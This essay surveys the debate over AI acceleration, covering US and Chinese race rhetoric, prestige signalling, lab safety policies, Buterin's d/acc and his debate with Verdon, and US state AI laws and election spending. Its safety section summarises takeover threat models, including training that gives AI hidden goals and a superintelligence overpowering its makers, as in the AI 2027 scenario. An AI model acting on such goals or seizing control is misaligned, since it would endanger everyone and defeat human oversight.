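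Most of the speech was about AI's effects. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and promised workers higher wages and better benefits, which economists can check. He ended with a grander claim, prompted by a sword he had been shown that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025) records him saying that holding back on AI would change not only economic output but also the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. He added that this did not mean throwing out every concern about safety.

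That July, the White House published its detailed policy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". The Atlantic Council, a think tank, summarised it as fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, exports of complete AI systems to allies, and an end to what the White House calls ideological bias in AI. President Trump's preamble, quoted in Carvao (2025), says new technologies could "reshape the global balance of power". The plan also compares the AI race to the space race, which America won, and says America must win this one too. The White House collected praise for the plan in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), in which Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, said that America had "triumphed in every industrial era—from steel to energy".

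In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission, which combines the supercomputers and scientific data of the Department of Energy's national laboratories into one platform for AI research. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. That is a better goal than winning a race, because America could stay ahead of every other country and still miss it.

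History gives some reason to doubt that developing a technology first makes a nation rich. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that pulled ahead in past industrial revolutions were those that spread a broadly useful technology through their whole economy, often one they had not invented. If Ding is right, a government that wants prosperity should worry less about who has the best AI model and more about whether hospitals and small manufacturers can use older ones.

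### National rejuvenation and the "Industrial Party"

Chinese leaders tie technology to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", which President Xi Jinping wants to complete by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In the official history, China missed the Industrial Revolution and then suffered a century of humiliation by countries that had industrialised. By that account, falling behind in AI would repeat the mistake.

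Dreyer (2024), in *The State of Chinese Science*, quotes Xi telling the country in October 2022 to treat science and technology as "our primary productive force". A 2017 government plan had already aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Dreyer also notes that the Chinese Academy of Sciences has ranked first in the Nature Index, a count of papers in leading journals, since the index began. More recent Chinese policy is closer to Ding's advice. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of 70% adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

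Among ordinary Chinese internet users, the closest thing to e/acc is the "Industrial Party" (*gongye dang*), a current of opinion rather than a political party. The label spread after 2011, when the nationalist writer Wang Xiaodong contrasted people who care about industry with a "sentimental party" of literary intellectuals. Supporters think factories and engineers explain the rise of the West better than elections or philosophy. They like physical measures of progress, such as steel and electricity output, and many enjoy science fiction about humanity's future in space. Unlike Verdon, they expect a strong state to organise the work and the nation to benefit.

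Chinese scholars often criticise American accelerationism more harshly than Western scholars do. Gao, in *从独占幻想到全球共享* ("From the fantasy of monopoly to global sharing"), accuses the United States of wanting to keep the gains from AI to itself, and gives China the task of spreading them. *加速主義* (2026) ("Accelerationism"), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, asks in its subtitle whether the doctrine is a "Washington Consensus 2.0", a reference to the free-market policies that American-backed lenders once urged on poor countries. China Policy's *'accelerationism'* suggests that one attack on Silicon Valley, by analysts at a Chinese science-policy academy, is also a veiled critique of Beijing's own treatment of technological supremacy as a patriotic duty.

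### Lu Zhoulai's critique

The most direct Chinese attack on the idea that fast AI proves prosperity is *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点* ("AI acceleration may become the perfect detonation point for capitalism"), published in June 2026 by Lu Zhoulai, a professor at China's National Innovation Institute. Lu (2026) reads American acceleration as a sign of anxiety, arguing that the United States is speeding up because growth has slowed and it fears losing its dominance.

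Lu builds the argument on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of "creative destruction", in which new technologies ruin old industries and renew capitalism. Railways and electricity took decades to build, so societies had time to adjust their institutions, and the gains eventually reached workers through jobs and higher wages. Lu thinks AI is different because a handful of American companies took control of the models, chips and data within a few years, and because workers' share of income keeps shrinking while the owners of capital collect the gains. The result is "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among ordinary people. Lu finds it ironic that right-wing accelerationists may cause the collapse of capitalism that left-wing ones hoped for.

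Ghost GDP is a useful idea because growth figures are misleading when a country's output rises but most households gain little. Lu is less careful with numbers, and gives no source for the extraordinary claim that each new AI job in America destroys dozens of old ones.

Lu accepts that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 25%, but says that Chinese models have led global usage since early 2026 and account for over half of the world market in exported AI output. Lu takes this as evidence that China offers poorer countries another path. But these are market shares, which an American official might also boast about, and they don't show whether Chinese workers are better off. They also weaken the charge of monopoly, because a few American companies can't control the market if Chinese models already supply half of it.

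### How costly displays work

The economist Thorstein Veblen explained in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) why people pay more for things that work no better than cheaper ones. A handmade silver spoon cost a hundred times as much as an aluminium one and was no better for eating soup. Guests admired it because most people could not afford it. Veblen called this conspicuous consumption.

Later economists worked out when such a display tells onlookers anything. Let B be the benefit of being taken for rich, and let the display cost a rich person c₁ and a poor person c₂. Onlookers can trust it if

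c₁ < B < c₂

Only rich people then find the display worth buying. For example, if B is 10 and the display costs a rich person 6 and a poor person 15, only the rich person will buy it. If a loan brings the poor person's cost down to 8, both will buy it, and onlookers can't tell from it who is rich.

In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), the political scientist Lilach Gilady applies Veblen's idea of conspicuous consumption to governments, arguing that states buy some things, including aircraft carriers and very large science projects, partly because they are expensive. Thailand bought a small carrier from Spain in the 1990s. The ship has had no fighter jets since 2006 and spends most of its time in port, but it still makes Thailand one of the few countries that own a carrier.

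A display proves only that someone had the resources for it. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, it showed that it could build powerful rockets, but not that its citizens lived well. Many Soviet families still shared a kitchen with their neighbours. Two years later, at an American exhibition in Moscow, Vice President Richard Nixon conceded to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the Soviets might be ahead in rocket thrust. Nixon then showed him a washing machine, which was a more relevant display of prosperity than a rocket.

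AI is hard to display because a company's best model may be secret, so outsiders look at test scores, chips and gigawatts of data centres instead. Some of the most impressive displays are cheap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek astonished investors with a model that it said had cost under $6 million for its final training run. DeepSeek gained prestige by spending little, which Veblen's theory doesn't explain well, because people were admiring its skill more than its wealth.

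### Apollo

Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon, was meant to win national prestige from the start. On 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". Kennedy later told NASA's administrator, "I'm not that interested in space." In a May 1961 report, the heads of NASA and the Defense Department wrote that successes in space brought national prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value was "marginal or economically unjustified".

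A Moon landing suited the purpose because it was difficult. Both countries would need a much bigger rocket than either had, which reduced the Soviet lead. Apollo cost about $26 billion at the time, or about $260 billion in 2020 dollars, and in 1966 NASA took more than 4% of the federal budget. The Soviet Union tried to build its own Moon rocket, the N1, but all four test flights failed. The United States could meet the cost and the Soviet Union could not, as the inequality requires, so the landing in July 1969 was reliable evidence of American capability.

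The Apollo programme also had benefits unrelated to prestige. In the early 1960s its guidance computer used more than half of the integrated circuits made in the United States, which helped a young industry cut its prices. But a display loses most of its value once the audience has seen it, whereas electric lighting remained useful after other cities had installed it. NASA cancelled the last three planned Moon landings, and no one has walked there since December 1972.

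### The case for display

Prestige can still be worth paying for, partly because public demonstrations of AI can deter rivals. Without them, rivals who can't see inside a laboratory have to guess what it can do, and a wrong guess could start a war. Demonstrations can also win allies. A government choosing whose AI its hospitals and ministries will rely on will want a supplier that will still be among the leaders in ten years, and the American plan to export complete AI systems depends on such choices.

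The third reason is morale. SpaceX's prospectus opens with Musk's remark that people want to wake up and think the future will be great. Apollo drew many young people into science and engineering, and a country that never attempts anything difficult may struggle to recruit engineers for duller work.

I don't think any of this is foolish, but each benefit can fail to appear. Sputnik frightened Congress into founding NASA and spending heavily on scientific education, so a display meant to discourage a rival can instead provoke it to greater effort. The evidence that such displays raise morale is also weaker than people remember. The historian Roger Launius found that most Americans in the 1960s did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except for a short time around the first landing.

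### Contests for rank

The more serious objection is that prestige depends on rank, and only one country can be first. A contest for rank rewards speed whether or not the technology benefits anyone.

Suppose two countries can each develop a technology carefully or fast. A country that goes fast loses 2 points to waste and mistakes. If one gets ahead, it gains 5 points of prestige and the other loses 5.

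| | Other country goes carefully | Other country goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **We go carefully** | 0 | −5 |
| **We go fast** | 3 | −2 |

The numbers in the table are our scores. Going fast is better for us whatever the other country does, since we score 3 instead of 0 if it is careful and −2 instead of −5 if it goes fast. The other country reasons in the same way, so both go fast and score −2. Neither gets ahead, and each scores 2 points less than if both had been careful. The scores don't depend on how useful the technology is, so the result would be the same for a cure for malaria as for something useless.

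Defenders of the race can reply that AI, unlike a flagpole, is useful in itself. If building it fast also brings each country 3 points of real benefit, from better medicines for example, then both score 1 when both go fast, and both gain from the race. They can add that a country that dropped out might risk its military security as well as its prestige. Governments also have some choice about what they compete over, and a contest to cut cancer deaths would put their desire for prestige to better use.

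This is a good reply, but it rests on the 3 points of benefit, and a country's lead over its rival isn't evidence that they exist. A government would have to look for them in its citizens' wages and health, which it could have done without a race. Kennedy seems to have had doubts about competing. In September 1963, two years after choosing the Moon because America could get there first, he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go together.

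## Safety-first positions and defensive acceleration

The people e/acc supporters call "doomers" and "decels" all think advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but they disagree about what to do. Some want governments to ban the most powerful AI. Others work at the companies building it and hope to keep it safe. Buterin, who debated Verdon in March 2026, wants most technology to advance faster and treats AI as the main exception.

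### Stopping before superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have both worked on AI risk for many years, argue for a stricter counterpart to Kennedy's idea of going together instead of racing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They think it would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's.

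The safety-first argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers set up a network containing billions of numbers, and a training program adjusts them until the outputs score well, so no engineer writes the model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read the finished numbers and work out all of the system's goals.

Training rewards behaviour, so it can give a system goals that merely happened to go with good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Verdon thinks mismatches of this kind make pleasure a poor guide for people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them in machines too, where they would be more dangerous because a superintelligence could overpower its makers. Having a use for the land, energy and materials that people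 live on would be reason enough to do so, even if it hated no one.

Engineers usually fix safety problems by trial and error. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators find the cause and the next aeroplane is safer. But the first AI able to overpower its makers is also the first real test of whether their methods work on an AI that strong, and if the methods fail, the makers may not get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a space probe, which nobody can go and repair after launch.

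The argument is stronger as a case that catastrophe is possible than as a case that it is inevitable. No one inspected evolution's results partway through, whereas AI companies test and retrain their models all the time. People also kept much of what evolution gave them, including the love most parents feel for their children. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain than the evidence allows, but their policy can be justified without that certainty. If there is only one try, even a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody is a strong reason not to make it.

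They want an international authority to monitor every large collection of AI chips. They suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without its supervision. They would also ban publishing research that makes training more efficient. If a country built a secret data centre and ignored every warning, the treaty's members would have to be willing to bomb it. Verdon complains that a pause would mean policing hobbyists in their basements, which is true of this proposal.

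A much milder demand won far more support. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a one-sentence call to ban the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, signed it. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

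People with such different politics could sign the statement partly because it leaves out the hard questions of who would enforce the ban and how an inspector would tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary one. The first condition may also be impossible to meet, since scientists rarely reach consensus about a machine that nobody has built. Supporters can answer that drug companies must also prove their products safe before selling them. But a drug company can start by testing on a few dozen volunteers, and nobody has proposed a trial of superintelligence that would put so few people at risk.

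Some people who expect disaster by default still hope to reach superintelligence by a safer route. One is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose views Rodriguez describes in introducing an interview for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo expects a race to build a robot economy run by superintelligent AI, because whoever builds one first will gain enormous economic and military advantages. He expects the race to end in AI takeover and human extinction, but gives a roughly 25–30% chance to a better future in which countries sign agreements on AI development, verify compliance through the hardware, and choose a superintelligence's values democratically.

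### Building under conditions

The leading AI companies also say their products could become catastrophically dangerous. They have promised to continue developing them only while their safeguards are adequate for the risks. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Under these policies, a company lists abilities that would be dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. If a model has one of these abilities, or comes close, the company must add protections before releasing it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 would seriously help someone with basic technical training who wanted to make such a weapon. It released the model with extra filters on its answers and tighter security against theft.

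The companies argue that they should build at all because someone else will do it anyway. If that is true, a careful company that drops out leaves the lead to a careless one. If it stays, it can study the strongest models much better than outsiders can and show governments which rules are practical. Unlike e/acc supporters, people who hold this view accept in principle that a bad test result should delay a model, however much money the delay costs.

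However, each company writes its own rules, runs most of the tests and can change both. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Each change makes sense for a company that fears losing its place, but together they put the companies back in a contest for rank in which each moves fast because the others might.

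In October 2026 Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wants safety research to continue elsewhere, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

Whether Bengio's advice is good depends on how much safety staff can change from inside a company. If they can delay a dangerous model, leaving hands that decision to colleagues who care less about safety. Otherwise, their main contribution may be to reassure the public. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", which suggests that his influence was limited. But he then joined Anthropic, presumably because he thought some companies listen more than others, and Bengio's advice makes little allowance for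 that possibility.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm and rejects the idea that the best we can do is keep the world much as it is with "less greed and more public healthcare". But he thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking companies won't find the best direction by themselves.

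Buterin illustrated this with three versions of a well-known internet cartoon, which he described in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. In the accelerationist version, a bear chases a boy down a single road towards a bright castle, so he should run. In the anti-technology version, there is no bear, the bright castle is behind him and a dark one lies ahead, so he should stop. In Buterin's own version, the bear is still there but the road forks, with one branch leading to a bright castle and the other to a dark one, so the boy has to keep moving and choose the right road.

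The "d" in d/acc has several meanings. According to the page for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), a conference day on the subject in November 2024 promoted decentralisation, democracy and "differential" progress, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Its programme included defence against disease and hackers, brain technology, longer life and decentralised AI.

Defence against disease is the easiest to explain. Suppose each person with a new virus infects R others. If protective measures block a fraction f of infections, the outbreak shrinks when

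R × (1 − f) < 1

If each infected person infects three others on average (R = 3), a city has to block more than two-thirds of infections to end the outbreak. Better ventilation might block half, which would lower R to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. If ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs then blocked half of the remaining infections, R would fall to 0.75 and the outbreak would die out. Neither measure is enough alone, but both work without anyone knowing whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI model.

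Buterin likes defensive technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. He applies the same test to information. X's Community Notes system lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, and it shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, so no official decides what is true. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a person could prove to a website that they are over 18 without giving their name or date of birth.

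Buterin also uses these examples to answer the fear of tyranny, which Verdon shares. Where attack is easy, frightened people will accept a powerful ruler who promises to protect them. If buildings already filter the air and computers are hard to break into, the ruler has less to offer. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that giving one organisation control of AI to prevent disaster could create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". Wiblin thought Buterin's essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a prominent anti-AI meme account had ever shared approvingly. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) wrote that Buterin's position combined ideas that people often think are in tension, and was not solely a call to stop, slow down or go faster.

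Investors also took up defensive acceleration. In 2024 the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a d/acc programme that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

Buterin treats AI as an exception because he isn't sure whether it is another tool, like the printing press, which frightened people and then made them freer, or one of the much rarer cases in which a more capable species displaces a less capable one. In 2024 he put the chance of a terrible outcome, such as extinction, at 8 or 9%, down from about 10% the year before. He lowered it partly because AI had improved more slowly over the previous year than many people had expected, a reason that no longer applies.

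Wiblin, whose own estimate of the risk was also close to 10%, called this an almost maximally inconvenient number. If the risk were one in 10,000, AI's benefits would easily justify going fast, and if it were one in two, continuing would be mad. Buterin compared the problem to COVID, which was hard to handle politically because it was only moderately deadly. Almost everyone would have supported strict measures against a disease that killed 45% of those infected, and a disease no worse than flu would not have needed them.

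Defensive technology has a weakness as a plan for AI. An air filter can stop a virus that an AI designed, but it can't stop the AI from trying something else. An AI that finds software flaws is also equally useful to those who repair them and those who exploit them. D/acc therefore works best if defenders have time to install what they invent, and Buterin has gradually said more about how to get that time.

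In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm it causes. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI installations would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies each supplied a new digital signature every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not stop some machines while exempting others.

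Six months later Buterin replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI wipes out humanity with engineered germs. He objected that the AI in the story acquires astonishing powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that a world able to cure cancer would probably be much better at stopping germs too. If he is right, there is less reason to help one supposedly trustworthy country or company race ahead to protect the rest. More recently he has spoken of "sanctuary technology", which a16z's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* explains as systems that help people to be safe and work together without taking away their freedom.

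### Buterin and Verdon in March 2026

The debate between Buterin and Verdon, released on 25 March 2026, lasted an hour and 38 minutes. The hosts were Eddy Lazzarin of a16z crypto, which belongs to Andreessen's investment firm, and Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs. Lazzarin makes the case against an AI pause in another episode, listed in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026), so he was not a neutral chairman. Buterin was also a fairly sympathetic opponent for Verdon, whereas Connor Leahy, whose earlier exchange with Verdon is the subject of *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, wants much tighter controls on AI.

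Both men fear that a small group will control AI, and both want open-source models that people can run on their own machines. They spent about 18 minutes on this subject and related hardware, and only eight on whether to slow AI down. Their arguments elsewhere show more fully why they want different policies despite agreeing on so much.

One difference is over what open source can achieve. Verdon hopes that if enough people have capable AI, nobody's will be strong enough to dominate. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this depends on how AI improves. Suppose developer A starts with an ability of 1.1 and developer B with 1. If both double every year, A will still be only 10% ahead after ten years. But better AI may also speed up AI research, so that the growth rate itself rises with ability. In the simplest version, an ability x grows at the rate x², which gives

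x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

where x₀ is the starting ability and t is time. At t = 0.9, A has reached 110 and B only 10, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. The formula soon runs off to infinity, which no real AI can do, but a milder version would still widen the gap. Buterin doubted that the competitors would stay "within sight of each other in the race". If he is right, giving everyone a similar AI today won't guarantee a balance of power for long.

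The hosts described the central question as whether anyone can steer acceleration. Verdon generally objects to steering because the best inventions are as hard to foresee as the worst. Buterin has a reasonable answer, because d/acc doesn't require anyone to predict individual inventions. A government can be fairly sure that cheap air filters will protect people without knowing who will invent the best one. Solar power is a precedent. Germany, China and other countries subsidised panels for years, and prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s.

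But subsidies of this kind only add to what people are already doing, so someone who agrees with Verdon could pay for both air filters and faster AI. The conflict begins if AI becomes dangerous before the defences are ready, because then someone has to choose between waiting for them and going ahead without them.

According to a brief account of the debate by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency site, Buterin said he was not against artificial general intelligence but thought it would be safer in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable. He argued that more computing power can't speed up the parts of progress that depend on involving people and respecting their circumstances. As an example of unbalanced acceleration, he pointed to American cities where some people build advanced technology while others are homeless.

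Verdon's standard reply to calls for a slowdown is that whoever keeps going will dominate whoever stops, a point on which he and Hsu agreed in the Manifold interview a few months later. Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Buterin told someone who made it online that he thought people often overstated China's determination to race to superintelligence, on little evidence. MEXC added that private investment in AI was nearly 12 times higher in the United States than in China, and that Chinese technology leaders complained of a severe shortage of chips. These facts show that China has been behind, but they don't show that it isn't racing. They do suggest that America could go somewhat more slowly without immediately losing its lead.

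Verdon also fears that whoever enforces a slowdown will end up ruling everyone. Buterin's signature scheme partly addresses this objection, because its operators could not favour one company over another and it would leave consumer hardware alone. But the scheme might fail if Verdon's company, Extropic, succeeds in making chips that deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. A 500-watt desktop computer could then do work that now takes five megawatts, enough to run five copies of Anthropic's Mythos by Verdon's rough estimate of the model's power use. Training a new model takes far more computing than running one, so limits on data centres would still slow training, but they would no longer slow everything that matters.

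Coinlive reported that Buterin questioned whether humanity could choose the eight-year path. That doubt puts him closer to Verdon than his policy suggests, but he thinks the attempt is worth making, while Verdon thinks it is dangerous.

Buterin and Verdon disagree more deeply about who should benefit in the end. Both expect people to merge with machines to some extent. Buterin's 2023 essay recommends brain–computer interfaces to help humans keep up with machines and stay in charge of their own future. Verdon also accepts machines that have no tie to humans.

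### What the growth is for

Many of the people e/acc supporters call decels want a future as grand as Verdon's. Yudkowsky began his career in the late 1990s hoping to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but changed his mind when he concluded that it would not be kind by default. He and Soares suggest making people more intelligent, perhaps through biotechnology, so that someone might eventually be able to build a safe superintelligence. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin writes that in two billion years the brightening Sun will have made the Earth very hard to live on, and that only human inventions such as space travel could have kept Earthly life going until then.

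The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction, then think hard about what kind of future is worth having, and only then commit to one, which could include settling the galaxy. Verdon would reverse much of this order, because he expects civilisation to become safer by growing and to discover what works by trying many things at once.

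Some people who signed the October 2025 statement don't share Ord's ambition to reach other galaxies and simply want to keep their jobs, their religion or their children's safety. Advocates of caution who do want humanity to expand into space disagree about how long to wait. Ord sets no deadline for his period of reflection, while Buterin, who worries about people dying of diseases that technology could cure, would find 400 years of it intolerable.

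## The conflict in American law and elections

Since 2025, American politicians have mostly argued about whether states may regulate AI companies while Congress has no general law on the dangers of advanced AI. They have not yet reached the question of whether to delay AI by four years or 400. Supporters of fast AI want either one light set of national rules or no rules. Supporters of caution defend the state laws, which they consider weak, because they have little else.

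### Attempts to stop the states

A federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, a principle lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the clause said that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

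Senators tried to save the clause by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years. The compromise collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew her support. Her state is the centre of the country music business and has a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

Later that month, the White House's AI Action Plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. In December, Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Because a president can't cancel state laws on his own, the order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with burdensome laws.

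The next attempt came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill yet. It would require the leading developers to hire federally licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough and whether the company was following them. In exchange, it would ban state laws about the development of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use them.

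The merit of that bargain depends on whether anyone can make a company fix the problems an auditor finds. The draft gave nobody that power, although an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. The bill had little chance of passing before the elections. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

### What the state laws require

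California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024 after heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors, including Andreessen's firm. A year later he signed Wiener's milder bill, SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of the largest AI developers |
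|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Follow a safety framework and, from 2028, pay independent auditors to check this every year |

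The laws make the leading companies' voluntary safety policies mandatory, but each company still writes its own framework. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Its law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

None of the three laws lets a state stop a company from releasing a model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislators first passed it, would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul got the ban removed in negotiations.

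Companies have some reason to complain about answering to several states at once, but the duties are so similar that one document could satisfy most of them. The better explanation for the industry's efforts is that states can tighten a law once they have passed it. Illinois's audit requirement already goes further than anything California requires.

### "The United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country"

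The dispute intensified sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called for slower development. Trump told the chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

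Officials blamed effective altruism. That week the X account @DoWCTO posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Mother Jones' *The Defense Department is posting QAnon memes* (2026) reports that the account belongs to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Emil Michael, who heads that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

On 16 September an account linked to what the administration calls the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist in front of the Pentagon. Mathur (2026) gives the caption in *P(doom)* as "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". An Economist leader reprinted in Hindustan Times, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, attributes the pledge to the Pentagon itself. On 17 September *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described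 an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) gives two less philosophical motives. The administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown would sink a stock market that AI companies had pushed up. The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public, since 63% of Americans in a Politico poll that Forlini cites thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

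### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

American antitrust law forbids even unwritten agreements between competitors to restrict what they sell, but whoever brings a case must show that an agreement existed. If two petrol stations on the same street raise their prices on the same morning, the owners may have made a deal, or one may have seen the other's new price and matched it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that similar behaviour alone is not enough for such a case to go forward.

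The companies can also point to a 1961 ruling by the Court that allows competitors to campaign together for a law even if it would reduce competition. That ruling probably protects chief executives who ask governments to slow everyone down. They would be at greater legal risk if they privately agreed to postpone their next models, because good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that it had banned competitive bidding to keep buildings safe, and the Court rejected the argument.

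The lawsuit looks weak, but the law behind it is an obstacle to a voluntary pause because competing companies can't simply agree to stop. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Verdon's fear of a few companies running AI together gives e/acc supporters a principled reason to oppose the waiver, though most would oppose a slowdown anyway.

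### Rival campaign groups

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, investors and AI executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces the model to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had shown how to frighten politicians by punishing a few of them. The main donors to Leading the Future included Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

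Opponents formed a rival network, Public First. The Israeli news site Ynet, drawing on Politico, describes their side as a surprising alliance of consumer campaigners, antitrust groups and engineers who got rich from a technology they feared. By late September 2026, Leading the Future had $125 million, and Public First's main fundraising group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

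The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
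|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules instead of state ones | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published in the week of the election. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, 85% against 59%, but many of its candidates had safe seats. A group that supported only candidates who were sure to win would have a perfect record without affecting any result. Most of Leading the Future's riskier choices lost. Two industry-backed committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

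The spending totals also leave out what donors gave elsewhere. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. With these contributions included, the wealthy supporters of fast AI heavily outspent its critics, but the election still went badly for them, since Democrats won both houses of Congress.

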